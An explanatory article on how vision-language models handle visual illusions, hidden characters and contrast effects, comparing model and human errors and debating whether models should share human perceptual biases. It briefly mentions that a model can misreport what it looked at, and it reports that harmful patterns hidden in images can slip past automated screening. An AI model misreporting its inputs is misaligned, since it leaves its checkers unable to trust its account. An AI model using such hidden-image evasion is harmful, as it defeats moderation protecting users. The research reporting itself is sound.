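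Whatever the exact cause, the models could recognise the characters once the picture had changed, so unfamiliar characters weren't the problem. Telling a model to imagine squinting barely helped. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 16.7% to 17.5% on textures and from 3.8% to 3.9% on scenes.

People didn't always see the characters at first glance either. Tu and colleagues report that the background distracted their participants at first. The participants then squinted or moved back, while the models had only one view.

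Because of this kind of failure, someone could post a harmful picture that people can read but that automatic screening software misses. When the researchers hid harmful patterns instead of ordinary characters, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 4.3% of them without the processing and 71.0% with it. These results also come from a test collection, so they don't show how often this happens on real websites.

### Errors that people share and errors they don't

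Classic contrast figures and IlluChar call for different checks. A model that gives the illusion answer to a contrast figure makes the same mistake as a person, whereas in IlluChar the model misses a word that people read.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misreads 100 cells of a heat map and a person checks them by eye. If the person misreads one cell in ten for unrelated reasons, they will catch about 90 of the errors. But if simultaneous contrast caused 80 of the errors and affects the person in the same way, those 80 readings will look correct to them. A checker who shares the model's bias therefore catches fewer of its errors, and a second VLM might share that bias too. Measuring the pixels with code avoids the problem, provided the code reads the right cells.

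Average scores don't measure how often people and models make the same errors on real charts. In *ThermEval*, the untrained Qwen model and people had almost the same average error at marked points, 2.88 and 2.73 degrees, but they may have gone wrong on entirely different pictures. To find out, researchers would need to compare the answers picture by picture and check whether both were too high or both too low.

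A person checking a model's answer is more likely to notice a mistake when the two see different things in an image, but only if the answer shows what the model read. A summary of a poster that leaves out a hidden word may look complete to someone who never saw the poster. If the model read something the person didn't see, the person may not be able to tell why it answered as it did. Asking the model to quote the text it used and say where it found it would give the person something to check, although a model can misreport what it looked at.

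### Should a model make human errors?

Joyce Chai, the senior researcher on the GVIL study, told Scientific American, "It could be good or bad for a model to align with humans." The article gives radiology as a case where it would be bad, because a tool that analyses medical images should ideally be free of visual error. If a patch of tissue looks darker to a doctor because of what surrounds it, a tool with the same bias can't correct the doctor. A tool that makes as many mistakes as the doctor could still be useful if its mistakes are different.

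Blake Richards, the neuroscientist who commented on GPT-4V's colour answers, argues the opposite about driving. People make mistakes behind the wheel all the time, and roads and safety systems allow for them. He worries that self-driving cars might make "weird errors" that nobody has prepared for. A car that made the same kinds of mistakes as people would be easier to predict.

This argument holds only if the vision system makes human-like errors across the whole task of driving, and sharing an illusion with people is poor evidence that it does. Claude models tend to pick the same grey square as people, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 read almost none of the hidden characters that people read easily. A car's vision system could judge colours under a street lamp as drivers do and still overlook something on the road that no driver would miss.

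The disagreement is also partly about which human tendency a model should copy. When a medical test strip is photographed under a yellow lamp, the light changes the pixels of both the strip and the printed colour chart beside it, so comparing the strip's raw pixel values with a chart stored in a computer could give the wrong result. A reader who allows for the lamp, as human vision does, has a better chance of getting it right. A digital heat map has no lamp to allow for, so any such adjustment is an error. A model can infer from the wording of a question which kind of answer the user wants, as the Claude models' different answers to physical and appearance questions suggest, but this helps only if the model still has the colour values it needs.
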